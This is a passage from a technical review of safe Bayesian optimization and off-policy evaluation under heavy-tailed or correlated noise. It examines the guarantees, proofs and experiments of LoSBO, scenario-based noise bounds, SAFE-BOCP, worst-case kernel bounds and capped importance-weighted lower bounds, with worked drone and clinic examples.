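In the tests, $L$ was computed from the true function and increased by 10 percent, which no engineer could do in practice. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* suggests deriving it from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. It cannot be estimated from trial runs, because those runs would already have to be safe. There is also no proof that LoSBO's safe set grows as SafeOpt's does, although the tests showed no problem.

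LoSBO's safety under heavy-tailed noise depends on the direction of the tails. Only noise that pushes a reading above the true value can make an unsafe setting look safe, and Fiedler and colleagues note that the limits on upward and downward noise may differ. In the earlier crash example, a crash produces an enormous downward error, but the upward error never exceeds about 0.1, the gap between a good flight's score of 0.05 and the true mean of −0.05. With $E$ slightly above 0.1, LoSBO correctly rejects the setting. However, the engineer can work out the 0.1 figure only by knowing how often the drone crashes and how much a crash lowers the score.

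If the noise has a heavy upper tail, no finite $E$ is certain to hold. If the mean square of the noise is at most $\sigma^2$ in every run, Markov's inequality and a union bound over 200 runs give $E = 447\sigma$ for a failure probability of at most 0.001. A limit that large would stop almost any exploration. An engineer who knows the full noise distribution can find a much smaller one.

### Bounding the noise by simulation

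*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) assumes that the engineer can simulate the noise. For run $t$, its algorithm draws $m_t$ independent noise values from the assumed distribution and uses the largest absolute value, $b_t$, as a bound on the noise in the actual reading.

The number of draws depends on two probabilities. The real noise may exceed $b_t$ with probability at most $\nu$, and $\kappa$ is the chance that the draws happen to be so small that this fails. When there is only one function to learn, all $m_t$ draws miss the most extreme fraction $\nu$ of the distribution with probability $(1-\nu)^{m_t}$. The algorithm therefore takes the smallest $m_t$ with

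$$(1-\nu)^{m_t} \le \frac{6\kappa}{\pi^2t^2}.$$

The right sides sum to $\kappa$ over all runs. With $\nu = 0.1$ and $\kappa = 0.001$, the values in all of the paper's experiments, run 1 needs $0.9^{m} \le 0.00061$, which takes 71 draws. In run 200 the right side is $1.5\times10^{-8}$, which takes 171 draws.

The confidence interval rests on an inequality for kernel ridge regression that holds for any noise values $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_t$ whatsoever:

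$$|f(x)-\mu_t(x)| \le \left(B+\frac{1}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{\eta_1^2+\dots+\eta_t^2}\right)s_t(x).$$

Earlier proofs use a sharper form of this inequality and then apply a supermartingale to the noise. Tokmak and colleagues instead replace each unknown $\eta_i$ with its simulated bound $b_i$ and multiply the square root by a factor slightly below 1. The rest works like SafeOpt. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\nu$ and confidence at least $1-\kappa$, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting and ends close to the best setting it can safely reach.

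These intervals barely narrow when a setting is repeated. After $t$ runs at one setting, $s_t$ is about $\sqrt{\lambda/t}$, and the square root of the summed squares is about $b\sqrt t$ if the bounds are all near $b$. The half-width is the product of these two divided by $\sqrt\lambda$, or about $b$. For normal noise, $b$ is typically 2.6 to 2.9 standard deviations over the first 200 runs, and the half-width never falls much below that. Catoni's interval, however, keeps narrowing with more runs.

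This also undermines the second half of the theorem, which holds only if the algorithm stops. Tokmak and colleagues infer that it stops if the factor in front of $s_t$ grows no faster than $\sqrt t$. However, the number of runs the theorem requires is proportional to the information gain times the square of that factor, and this product can remain larger than $t$ indefinitely. In their robot-arm experiment, the algorithm can stop only once the interval is narrower than 0.001, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, so each interval has a half-width of about 0.03 or more.

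### What the experiments test

In the first experiment, the noise was uniform between −0.001 and 0.001, and the new algorithm did about as well as a standard one with sub-Gaussian intervals. In the second, the noise was heavy-tailed and its scale depended on the setting $a$, with $|a|/5$ multiplying a Student's $t$ variable with ten degrees of freedom. Under this noise, the standard algorithm tried unsafe settings, while the new one explored more cautiously and stayed safe.

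But the standard algorithm was run with an assumed noise scale of $10^{-5}$. At $a = 0.5$ the actual standard deviation is 0.11, about 11,000 times as large. Normal noise with the same standard deviation would also have invalidated the algorithm's intervals, so the experiment can't show whether the heavy tails did any harm. They probably did little, because a Student's $t$ variable with ten degrees of freedom has a kurtosis of 4, not far above the 3 of normal noise. A fair comparison would set the standard algorithm's noise scale to at least 0.1 and count violations over many campaigns. Tokmak and colleagues report no such failure rates.

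The third experiment tuned two parameters of a controller for a Franka robot arm in simulation. Over 200 runs the reward increased and no run had a negative constraint value. The algorithm assumed normal noise, so the experiment did not test heavy tails. In every experiment it also assumed that the RKHS norm was 1. That was true by construction for the synthetic functions, but the norm for the robot arm is unknown.

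### One run at a time or all runs together

The proof has a gap that matters more than the choice of experiments. It derives the interval after run $t$ by assuming that the noise in every run up to $t$ lies within its bound, but the draws ensure only that the noise in each individual run exceeds its bound with probability at most $\nu$.

That premise usually fails, even if the simulated distribution is exactly right. In that case, the real noise in run $t$ is equally likely to rank anywhere among the $m_t+1$ values, so it exceeds all $m_t$ simulated draws with probability $1/(m_t+1)$. Over 200 independent runs, 1.3 readings on average break their bounds, and the chance that none does is about 26 percent, compared with the theorem's guarantee of 90 percent.

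Its conclusion may still be true, because the interval uses only the sum of the squares, and slack in the other runs normally offsets an exceedance in one. Proving this would require a different argument. The simplest fix is to divide both probabilities among the runs. In a campaign of 200 runs, each run gets $\nu/200$ and $\kappa/200$, which requires about 24,400 draws per run.

Drawing more values takes little computing time, but it raises the bounds. For normal noise, the typical bound increases from 2.9 standard deviations with 171 draws to 4.2 with 24,400. For the earlier example in which the noise exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, it increases from 3.6 to 19. The repaired argument needs the correct noise distribution for each run but not independence between runs, so it also covers noise that carries over from one run to the next, provided the noise doesn't depend on the setting.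 The total failure probability is then at most $\nu+\kappa$, or about 10 percent per campaign with the published values. Reducing $\nu$ to 0.001 would take about a hundred times as many draws and raise the bounds again.

### Where the simulated noise comes from

The method requires a noise distribution that the engineer can sample, which is a stronger requirement than the moment bound it replaces. When only a sub-Gaussian scale $\sigma$ is known, Tokmak and colleagues suggest sampling from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They reason that it has the heaviest tails the condition allows, but some noise that satisfies the condition takes large values more often. For example, noise that equals $+4\sigma$ or $-4\sigma$ with a total probability of 0.00067 and is otherwise zero also satisfies it, and normal noise is that large only about a tenth as often.

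They also mention building the distribution from data. Values drawn from a record can't be larger than the largest one recorded, so a record of crash-free flights again gives an interval that doesn't account for crashes. Simulated draws can represent rare events only if the engineer has put those events into the simulator with roughly the right frequency and size.

### Exploring first and optimizing later

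*Safe Online Convex Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Observation Noises* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) assumes only a moment bound on the noise. The learner chooses a setting $x_t$, a vector of $d$ numbers, and an adversary then picks a convex loss function. The settings must satisfy $m$ linear constraints $\theta_i^\top x \le b_i$. The learner knows the limits $b_i$ but not the vectors $\theta_i$, and each run gives it a noisy reading of every $\theta_i^\top x_t$. In a communication network, for example, a limit could be the maximum permitted radiated power.

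The learner starts with a safe setting $x_s$ and knows its exact constraint values. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap between these values and their limits. During an exploration phase of $T_0$ runs, the learner tries random variations of the safe setting,

$$x_t = (1-\gamma)x_s+\gamma\zeta_t,$$

where $\zeta_t$ is a random vector with mean zero and length at most 1. A small enough $\gamma$ keeps all of these settings safe, whatever the noise does.

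Yang and colleagues take $\gamma = \Delta/L_\theta$ from earlier work, where $L_\theta$ is the maximum length of the vectors $\theta_i$. This value is sometimes too large. Suppose the permitted settings are the numbers from −1 to 0.1 and the known safe setting is −0.5. Then $\Delta = 0.5$, $L_\theta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, and the draw $\zeta_t = 1$ gives the setting 0.25, which is unsafe. The smaller value $\gamma = \Delta/(L_\theta(1+L))$, where $L$ now stands for the maximum length of a permitted setting, is always small enough, because $\zeta_t$ and $x_s$ are at most $1+L$ apart. This slows exploration but doesn't affect the growth rate of the regret.

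After the exploration phase, the learner estimates each $\theta_i$ by regression and computes a confidence set around the estimate. From then on, it uses only settings that satisfy the constraints for every vector in the confidence sets. It follows the gradient of the losses within this region and ignores any further constraint readings.

Unlike SafeOpt, this learner chooses its exploratory settings independently of earlier noise, so the regression weights are fixed with respect to the noise, as in the batches suggested in the previous section. It also computes its confidence sets only once, so it doesn't need the confidence sequence that SafeOpt needs. But it requires linear constraints, and its safe region never grows after the exploration phase.

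### Three ways to estimate the constraints

A longer exploration phase costs more but gives a more accurate safe region. The exploratory runs contribute regret of order $T_0$. With a moment bound of order $1+\varepsilon$, the estimation error shrinks like $T_0^{-\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$, and over $T$ runs the overly cautious region costs about $T$ times that. The two terms balance at

$$T_0 \approx T^{(1+\varepsilon)/(1+2\varepsilon)},$$

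and the regret is of the same order. A variance bound gives $T^{2/3}$, the same rate that earlier work had proved for sub-Gaussian noise. At $\varepsilon = 1/2$ the rate is $T^{3/4}$.

Ordinary least squares already achieves this power of $T$, but its confidence radius grows like $\delta^{-1/(1+\varepsilon)}$. Yang and colleagues offer two alternatives in which $\delta$ enters only through a logarithm. In the median-of-means version, the learner repeats each exploratory setting $k = \lceil 24\ln(m/\delta)\rceil$ times and computes $k$ separate regressions, the $j$-th from the $j$-th reading at each setting. It then keeps the estimate with the smallest median distance to the others. The truncation version drops a reading from a sum if the reading's weighted size exceeds a threshold. As in the earlier truncation methods, the moment bound must cover the readings themselves.

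The paper contains no experiments, so we can compare the versions only by their formulas. The table gives the shortest exploration phase for which each theorem applies. It assumes two-dimensional settings, four constraints, a noise variance of at most 1, $\Delta = 0.5$, vectors of length at most 1, a regularization of 1 and the corrected $\gamma$.

| Estimator | $\delta = 0.001$ | $\delta = 0.00001$ |
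|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 25 million runs | 2.5 billion runs |
| Median-of-means | 65 million runs | 100 million runs |
| Truncation | 0.7 million runs | 1.0 million runs |

At $\delta = 0.001$, median-of-means needs more exploration than ordinary least squares, even though the paper introduced it as an improvement. Repeating each setting 200 times adds more runs than the better dependence on $\delta$ saves, so median-of-means needs less exploration only at much smaller failure probabilities. Truncation needs far fewer runs in both columns, but 0.7 million exploratory runs are still too many for a drone. They might be feasible for a system that takes thousands of readings per second. Less noise or a larger gap would reduce all of these numbers.

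### Repeated settings with the same error

The median-of-means version is especially vulnerable to noise that carries over from one measurement to the next, because the learner repeats each setting many times in a row. The proof shows that each regression lies within a distance $\xi$ of the truth with probability at least 3/4. If the $k$ regressions are independent, the chosen one lies within $3\xi$ except with probability $e^{-k/24}$, so $\delta$ enters only through a logarithm.

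Suppose a draught lasts for all 200 flights at one setting and changes before the next setting. The 200 readings at that setting contain the same error, and each goes into a different regression, so all 200 regressions give nearly the same estimate. Their agreement therefore isn't evidence of accuracy, and the chosen estimate is no more reliable than a single regression with one reading per setting. With a variance bound, Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of an error above $3\xi$ to 1/108 per constraint, or 3.7 percent for four constraints, while the target was 0.1 percent. Choosing a smaller $\delta$ adds repetitions, but they contain the same errors, so the bound stays at 3.7 percent.

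The learner can make its regressions less dependent on one another by drawing all the exploratory settings in advance and going through the whole list repeatedly, so that each regression uses readings from a separate pass. If the dependence fades at a known rate, leaving gaps between passes makes the regressions nearly independent, as in median-of-means with gaps. Errors within a pass remain correlated, so the variance bound has to be multiplied by the variance inflation. In the example, one pass takes more than 300,000 runs, so the gaps would add almost nothing to the length of the exploration phase.

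## What can be guaranteed when the dependence is unknown or never fades?

Blocking, gaps between groups and delayed readings all require the engineer to know how fast the dependence fades. If that rate is unknown, or if all runs share an offset, the engineer can assume a hard limit on the size of the noise and plan for the worst function that could have produced the readings. If some violations are tolerable, the engineer can instead limit how often they happen. This requires far less knowledge about the function.

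### The worst function that fits the readings

LoSBO applies a noise limit to one reading at a time, while *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* combines all the readings. It assumes that the true function has RKHS norm at most $B$ and that the noise energy, the sum of the squared noise values, is at most $W^2$. If no noise value in $n$ runs exceeds $b$ in size, $W^2 = nb^2$ is a valid choice. The lower bound at a setting $x$ is the smallest value of $f(x)$ among all functions $f$ that satisfy both limits and reproduce the readings $y_i = f(x_i)+\eta_i$.

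This looks like a search over infinitely many functions, but it reduces to a search over one number. For any $\lambda > 0$, the two limits together imply

$$\|f\|^2+\frac1\lambda\sum_i\eta_i^2 \le B^2+\frac{W^2}{\lambda}.$$

Kernel ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ makes the left side as small as the data allow, namely $y^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y$. Whatever remains of the budget limits how far the true function can lie from the ridge estimate:

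$$|f(x)-\mu_\lambda(x)| \le \beta_\lambda\, s_\lambda(x), \qquad \beta_\lambda^2 = B^2+\frac{W^2}{\lambda}-y^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y.$$

Here $\mu_\lambda$ and $s_\lambda$ are the posterior mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian process with noise variance $\lambda$. Every $\lambda$ gives a valid interval, and the paper proves that the best $\lambda$ gives the exact worst case. The best $\lambda$ usually differs between settings and between the two ends of an interval, so it isn't an estimate of the actual noise variance. Stopping the search for the best $\lambda$ early gives a wider interval that is still valid.

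Suppose both flights in the earlier example (at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, with $B = 1$ and noise of at most 0.1) give a reading of 0.5. At the untried setting $x = 0.5$, the choice $\lambda = 0.01$ gives an interval from 0.003 to 1.13. The best choices of $\lambda$, about 0.06 for the lower end and 0.14 for the upper, narrow it to between 0.16 and 0.91. The setting passes the safety check, which it would fail under the split bound of Teutsch and colleagues, with its half-width of 0.93. The function that attains the lower end equals 0.4 at both tested settings, which would make both readings 0.1 too high, so the worst case already includes a shared error.

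### What it costs to allow any correlation

The argument never multiplies probabilities, so it holds regardless of how the errors are related, whether their mean is zero, or how the learner chose its settings. The interval is also valid after every run, with no need for a confidence sequence, and the engineer may discard readings to save computing time, even after looking at them.

The price is easiest to see when the drone flies one setting $n$ times and the norm limit plays no role. The sum of squared deviations from a candidate value $m$ is $n s^2 + n(\bar y-m)^2$, where $\bar y$ is the average reading and $s^2$ the sample variance. This sum may not exceed $nb^2$, so the true value lies within

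$$\sqrt{b^2-s^2}$$

of the average. If all flights share a constant offset and have no other noise, $s = 0$ and the half-width is $b$ after ten flights and after ten million. It has to be, because an offset of $+b$ and one of $-b$ are both consistent with such data. Under independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ below $b$, the half-width still levels off at $\sqrt{b^2-\sigma^2}$.

The same formula works for the engineer who used an unsafe candidate only after positive readings, so that the average settled near +0.2 instead of −0.3. The noise never exceeds $b = 1$ in size and the sample variance is 0.75, so the half-width is 0.5. The interval's lower end is therefore −0.3, and the candidate correctly fails the check.

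A simulation in the paper compared this worst-case interval with a standard 99 percent bound for sub-Gaussian noise on 1,000 random functions. The noise was independent and never exceeded 0.01. The worst-case interval was much narrower with few readings, but it stopped improving noticeably as readings accumulated, and the probabilistic bound, which benefits from independence, eventually became narrower.

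As with LoSBO, no finite limit is certain to hold when the noise is unbounded, and a limit that holds with high probability is useful only if the tails are light. If the noise has normal tails of scale $\sigma$, a union bound over 1,000 runs gives $b = 5.4\sigma$ at $\delta = 0.001$, whatever the dependence. If only the variance is known, Markov's inequality gives $W^2 = n\sigma^2/\delta$, and the half-width for a repeated setting stays at about $32\sigma$ however many times the drone flies. No method could do much better without further assumptions, because the flights may be perfectly correlated.

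### More detailed noise limits

The energy limit allows a single reading to account for all the noise energy. After 100 runs with noise of at most $b$, it permits one error of $10b$. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by allowing several limits at once, each of the form $\eta^\top P_j\eta \le W_j^2$. One limit per run bounds every noise value separately, and a limit that involves several runs can describe errors known to be related. The formula keeps its structure, but each limit has its own $\lambda_j$, and the term $W^2/\lambda$ becomes a sum over the limits. Lahr and colleagues prove that any point where the gradient is zero is a global optimum, so ordinary gradient descent can't get stuck at a worse one. The new version also covers functions with several outputs and drops the earlier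 requirement that no setting be measured twice.

The example simulates a quadrotor whose acceleration measurements are disturbed by wind. The wind can be eight times as strong horizontally as vertically, so the noise limit is an ellipse that rotates with the drone's tilt. The table shows the average computing time per bound and the average excess width, where 0 is the exact worst case and 1 is the width before any data.

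| Method | 100 measurements | 1,000 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimization, ellipse | 0 (0.66 s) | 0 (303 s) |
| 100 gradient steps, ellipse | 0.00 (1.5 s) | 0.15 (5.1 s) |
| Exact optimization, one limit for all directions | 0.22 (0.19 s) | 0.19 (34 s) |
| Earlier closed formula, one limit for all directions | 0.70 (0.01 s) | 0.71 (0.05 s) |

Describing the wind's direction therefore narrows the bound considerably. The theorem covers correlated noise, but the simulation drew each gust's direction independently, so it didn't test that case. Both papers still require a known $B$.

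### Limiting the rate of violations

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) introduces SAFE-BOCP, an algorithm that does not need $B$. It guarantees that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the $T$ runs in a campaign use an unsafe setting. It builds its safe set as SafeOpt does, except that the factor multiplying the posterior standard deviation depends on the violations so far.

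Suppose first that the learner observes the constraint without noise. Let $v_t = 1$ if run $t$ was unsafe and 0 otherwise. The algorithm keeps a score $A_t$, which starts below 1, and updates it with a step size $c$:

$$A_{t+1} = A_t + c\,(v_t-\alpha_0), \qquad \alpha_0=\frac{T\alpha-1-(1-A_1)/c}{T-1}.$$

The algorithm first clips the score $A_{t+1}$ to between 0 and 1, then sets the factor for the next run to $\Phi^{-1}\big((A_{t+1}+1)/2\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. When the score is 1, the factor is infinite and only the initial safe set $S_0$ remains.

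With $T = 50$, $\alpha = 0.3$, $c = 2$ and $A_1 = 0$, the rate $\alpha_0$ is 0.28. If the first run is unsafe, the score rises to 1.45 and the learner has to return to $S_0$. The factor is 1.6 after one safe run there, 0.45 after two, and zero after three. The learner may then try any setting whose predicted value is at least zero, with no margin.

The proof relies only on this retreat. The score can rise above 1 only through a violation, and no further violation can then occur until it falls below 1 again. It therefore never exceeds $1+c(1-\alpha_0)$. Since the score counts violations minus an allowance, this limits total violations to $T\alpha$ for any constraint function. A learner that tried settings at random until it had used up its allowance, and then stayed in $S_0$, would have the same guarantee. The regression affects only how much performance the learner gains from its violations.

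The argument requires $\alpha_0 \ge 0$, but Zhang and colleagues state the theorem for every $\alpha > 0$. With $T = 100$, $\alpha = 0.01$, $c = 0.1$ and $A_1 = 0$, the rate $\alpha_0$ is negative, and the update would permit ten violations instead of one.

### Noisy feedback

Noise can make an unsafe run look safe, so the version for noisy readings counts every reading below a threshold $\omega > 0$ as a violation. Zhang and colleagues assume that the noise is independent from run to run and that the engineer knows an upper bound on the probability of large upward errors. They choose $\omega$ so that the noise in each run exceeds it with probability at most $1-(1-\delta)^{1/T}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm then counts every true violation, and the share of unsafe runs is at most $\alpha$.

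The independence assumption is almost unnecessary, because a union bound with failure probability $\delta/T$ per run gives the same guarantee under any dependence. For normal noise with $T = 25$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this raises $\omega$ only from 2.64 to 2.65 standard deviations. The tail bound must then cover each run's whole error, including any offset that the runs share.

Heavy tails matter more. If the engineer knows only that the noise has mean zero and a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$, the threshold in this example rises to $15.8\sigma$. If the engineer knows the shape of the tail, the threshold can be much lower. It is only 2.9 standard deviations for the symmetric noise that exceeds $x$ in size with probability $x^{-3}$. Zhang and colleagues also suggest estimating the tail from recorded noise, but this requires many independent samples. For $T = 25$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the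 permitted tail probability is 0.0042. By their inequality, estimating the noise's tail probability to within 0.002 with 95 percent confidence takes about 370,000 samples.

The paper's proof for the noisy version omits the case where a safe run in $S_0$ gives a reading below $\omega$, so the score may keep rising after the retreat. The conclusion is still correct when $\alpha_0 \ge 0$, because the score was below 1 at the last true violation, so the violations counted before it were within the allowance. But false alarms can confine the learner to $S_0$. The score rises on average whenever more than about 6 percent of readings count as violations. In one of the paper's simulations, the initial setting is safe, with a true value of 0.946, but at a noise variance of 0.1 the threshold is 0.83 and 36 percent of readings there count as violations.

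### How SAFE-BOCP performed

Most of the experiments compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt when SafeOpt's assumptions were wrong. In a noiseless simulation, both algorithms used a kernel whose lengthscale was three times too long. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and 50 runs, SafeOpt's share of unsafe runs stayed above 0.3 for a long stretch, while SAFE-BOCP's stayed below 0.3 throughout. SAFE-BOCP also found a better setting, reaching 97.5 percent of the best possible performance after 20 runs, compared with 94.5 percent for SafeOpt after 25. When the kernel and $B$ were correct, SafeOpt caused no violations and reached about 83 percent after 20 runs. SAFE-BOCP, which was allowed 10 percent violations, did only slightly better, at 84.5 percent.

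Zhang and colleagues also recommended films to ten users from a public data set, 100 films each, and counted a rating below 4 as unsafe. SafeOpt, with a guessed $B$ of 3, recommended films that users rated below 4, although it is designed to allow no violations. SAFE-BOCP kept the share of unsafe recommendations below each target. In a simulated chemical reactor with noisy readings, SAFE-BOCP met its target at every noise level, whereas SafeOpt met the same target only when the noise was large enough to make it cautious. All the noisy experiments used normally distributed noise, so they don't show how much performance SAFE-BOCP loses when noise is heavy-tailed or correlated.

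### Conformal prediction for dependent readings

SAFE-BOCP takes its update from online conformal prediction, which adjusts intervals after each error. The more common split version computes an interval once, from the absolute errors of a fitted model's predictions in $n$ calibration runs. The interval for the next reading is the model's prediction plus or minus the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest error. It contains the next reading with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the readings are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution.

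The method uses only the ranks of the errors, so it needs no moment bound and remains valid under heavy tails. It also remains valid when the readings share an offset, because equally correlated readings are exchangeable and the next reading contains the same offset. But the interval is for the next reading, and the true value may lie outside it.

Noise that carries over and fades is not exchangeable, and neither are readings that drift. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each past run a fixed weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and replace the ordinary quantile with a weighted one. For any joint distribution whatsoever, the coverage falls short of $1-\alpha$ by at most

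$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the original sequence of errors and the sequence with run $i$ and the new run exchanged. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version for any symmetric score.

The weights work well against drift. Suppose the readings are independent and someone replaced the tracking camera 500 runs ago, after 1,000 runs with the old one. With equal weights, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 67 percentage points. If each weight is 0.99 times that of the following run, the old readings carry only 0.65 percent of the total weight, so coverage falls by at most 0.65 percentage points. However, the interval is infinite if the weights add up to less than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$,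 which is 19 for $\alpha = 0.05$ and 999 for $\alpha = 0.001$.

The bound is weak when noise is persistent. Swapping a distant reading with the newest one breaks the correlation between each and its neighbours, however long the record is. For the two-valued noise used earlier, with the readings themselves as scores, $d_i$ for a distant reading is 0.07 at $\rho = 0.1$ and 0.49 at $\rho = 0.9$. With equal weights, the guaranteed coverage falls by nearly that much.

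Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, treat this case. They keep the standard method almost unchanged and assume that the process is stationary and β-mixing. The coverage is at least

$$1-\alpha-\varepsilon_{\text{cal}}-\delta_{\text{cal}}-\varepsilon_{\text{test}}.$$

The share of calibration errors below a threshold must lie within $\varepsilon_{\text{cal}}$ of the true probability of an error below that threshold, except with probability $\delta_{\text{cal}}$. The last term accounts for dependence between the new run and the data used to fit the model, and is zero if the two are independent. For the camera that repeats its previous error with probability 0.9, Chebyshev's inequality gives a total loss of at most 0.15 with 10,000 calibration runs and 0.03 with a million. Oliveira and colleagues report that the actual effect in their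 experiments was fairly small.

With either paper's method, an engineer can compute the interval without knowing anything about the dependence, but has to know something about it to say how much coverage is lost. When a learner chooses its next setting in response to earlier noise, Barber and colleagues' bound still holds formally, but it depends on distances nobody can calculate, and the other paper's result doesn't apply.

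### When one violation is too many

If a single violation could injure someone, a bound on the violation rate is the wrong guarantee. To rule out any violation in 200 flights, $\alpha$ would have to be below 1/200. $T\alpha$ is then less than 1, and SAFE-BOCP has no guarantee unless the learner never leaves $S_0$. Conformal intervals don't help much either, because if a drone crashes once in a thousand flights, a 95 percent interval can exclude every crash and still have its stated coverage.

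The worst-case kernel bound suits this situation because it rules out every violation if $B$ and the noise limits are correct. The drone cannot use any setting whose true value is too close to the safety limit, and more flights may never change that. The data can sometimes show that $B$ or the noise limits are wrong. If $\beta_\lambda^2$ is negative for any $\lambda$, no function within those limits could have produced the readings. But limits that are too small can also fit the data.

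SAFE-BOCP is the better choice for film recommendations, where a few bad suggestions do little harm. It needs a few settings that are certain to be safe and feedback that reveals violations, and it corrects itself when the model is wrong. The engineer should still ask whether violations may come in bursts, because a limit on their share doesn't control their timing. If the camera's errors cause 5 percent of readings to fall outside a conformal interval, those readings come in runs of about ten.

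Some systems have both kinds of limit. A drone might crash above one angular velocity and record blurred video above a lower one. The learner can use the worst-case bound to exclude any setting that might cause a crash, and use SAFE-BOCP to choose among the rest while keeping blurred flights within a permitted rate. SAFE-BOCP's guarantee still holds as long as $S_0$ respects both limits, because its proof requires only that the learner can always return to $S_0$.

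## Can a new policy be certified from logged data with heavy-tailed weights?

The methods described so far evaluate a setting by running it or others like it. But a clinic that wants to change its rule for insulin doses may need a guarantee before it runs the new rule. Off-policy evaluation uses the clinic's log of what happened under the old rule to estimate how well the new one would perform. Each rule, or policy, assigns a probability to every possible action. The method multiplies each logged result by a weight, and these weights can be heavy-tailed even when the results are bounded.

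### How the weights become extreme

A trajectory is one complete sequence of states, actions and rewards, and its return $R$ is the total reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Importance weighting multiplies the return by

$$w = \prod_{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

so trajectories that the new policy would produce more often count for more. The environment's own probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel. If the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might take, the weighted return $X = wR$ has expected value $\mu$, the true value of the new policy.

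Suppose a trajectory has 20 steps with two choices at each step. The old policy picks either choice half the time, and the new one picks the first choice 90 percent of the time. Each first choice multiplies the weight by 1.8, and each second choice multiplies it by 0.2. The mean weight is 1, but the mean squared weight is $1.64^{20}$, or about 20,000. A typical logged trajectory, with ten choices of each kind, has a weight of about 0.00004, while one with twenty first choices has a weight of $1.8^{20}$, or about 127,000. About 2 percent of logged trajectories account for 99 percent of the expected weight. Those with twenty first choices account for 12 percent, although they occur only about once in a million trajectories.

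With continuous actions, the weights may have no upper limit. For normally distributed actions, the weights have finite variance only if the new policy's variance is less than twice the old one's (*Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling*, 2018). A new policy with 1.5 times the old standard deviation violates this condition because its variance is 2.25 times the old one's.

### A lower bound from capped returns

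Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, cap each weighted return at a threshold $c$. Let $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$, with average $\bar Y$ and sample variance $V$. If the trajectories are independent, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mu \ge \bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The proof applies a version of Bernstein's inequality that uses the sample variance. This is safe because no value exceeds $c$, and the last term allows for a sample variance that is too small.

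Capping can only lower the expected value of $X$, so the bias makes the lower bound more cautious and needs no correction. The lower bound therefore holds without any limit on the moments of the weights. The earlier proof that some tail limit is unavoidable does not apply here, because it relied on mixing in an extremely low value and weighted returns cannot fall below zero.

The analyst must fix $c$ without looking at the data that enter the bound. A bad choice then loosens the bound but doesn't invalidate it. Thomas and colleagues set aside 5% of the trajectories and use them to choose the $c$ with the highest predicted lower bound. They then compute the bound from the other 95%.

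"High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation" compared four 95 percent lower bounds on a policy's expected return, using 100,000 trajectories from mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine must climb a hill. The weighted returns averaged 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, although the largest possible was above a billion.

| Bound | Result | What it depends on |
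|---|---|---|
| Capped returns | 0.154 | the chosen threshold |
| Anderson | 0.055 | the largest observed value |
| Empirical Bernstein, no cap | −129,703 | the largest possible value |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 | the largest possible value |

The last two bounds are uninformative because no return is below zero. Anderson's bound also requires all the trajectories to come from a single old policy, whereas the capped bound allows several fixed policies, each with its own threshold.

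The second test used a simulator that Thomas and colleagues built from a large company's website records. The old policy for choosing advertisements got about 0.0765 clicks per trajectory and the new one about 0.086. With two million trajectories, the lower bound on the new policy's value was 0.077, just above the old policy's value. With five million, it was 0.0803. They then deployed the new policy in the simulator, collected another million trajectories and computed the bound again. By a union bound, the chance that at least one of the three bounds is wrong could be as high as 15 percent.

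A robot can't collect millions of trajectories within weeks the way a busy website can. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) therefore describes exact bounds as impractical in robotics and uses approximate ones, which have no finite-sample guarantee.

### Why an upper bound on harm needs a transformation

If the weighted quantity is a harm, capping the weights biases the estimate downward, which can make an unsafe policy look safe. In the 20-step example, suppose harm occurs only when the first choice is taken at all 20 steps. The new policy then causes harm 12 percent of the time, but a log of 100,000 trajectories has a 91 percent chance of containing no such case. As in the crash example, the sample variance is then zero, and an interval based on it puts the upper limit on harm at zero.

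The remedy is to rescale the harm $H$ to between 0 and 1 and estimate the absence of harm, $1-H$. Its weighted version is nonnegative, so a lower bound from capped returns is valid, and 1 minus that bound is a valid upper limit on harm. In the example, 100,000 trajectories and a well-chosen threshold give a lower bound of about 0.30, so the upper limit on harm is about 0.70. Even a harmless policy would get almost the same limit, because the log hardly covers what the new policy would do.

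This limit remains valid even if the new policy takes actions that the old one never took. The weighted average of $1-H$ then leaves out those trajectories and is too low on average, which again errs on the cautious side. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) also controls the tail so that the 2015 inequality gives both upper and lower limits, but weighting whole trajectories still makes the interval wide.

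However, both bounds are valid only if the action probabilities in the log are correct. If the log understates the old policy's probability by 5 percent at every step, the weights after 20 steps are about 2.8 times too large.

### Returning no policy

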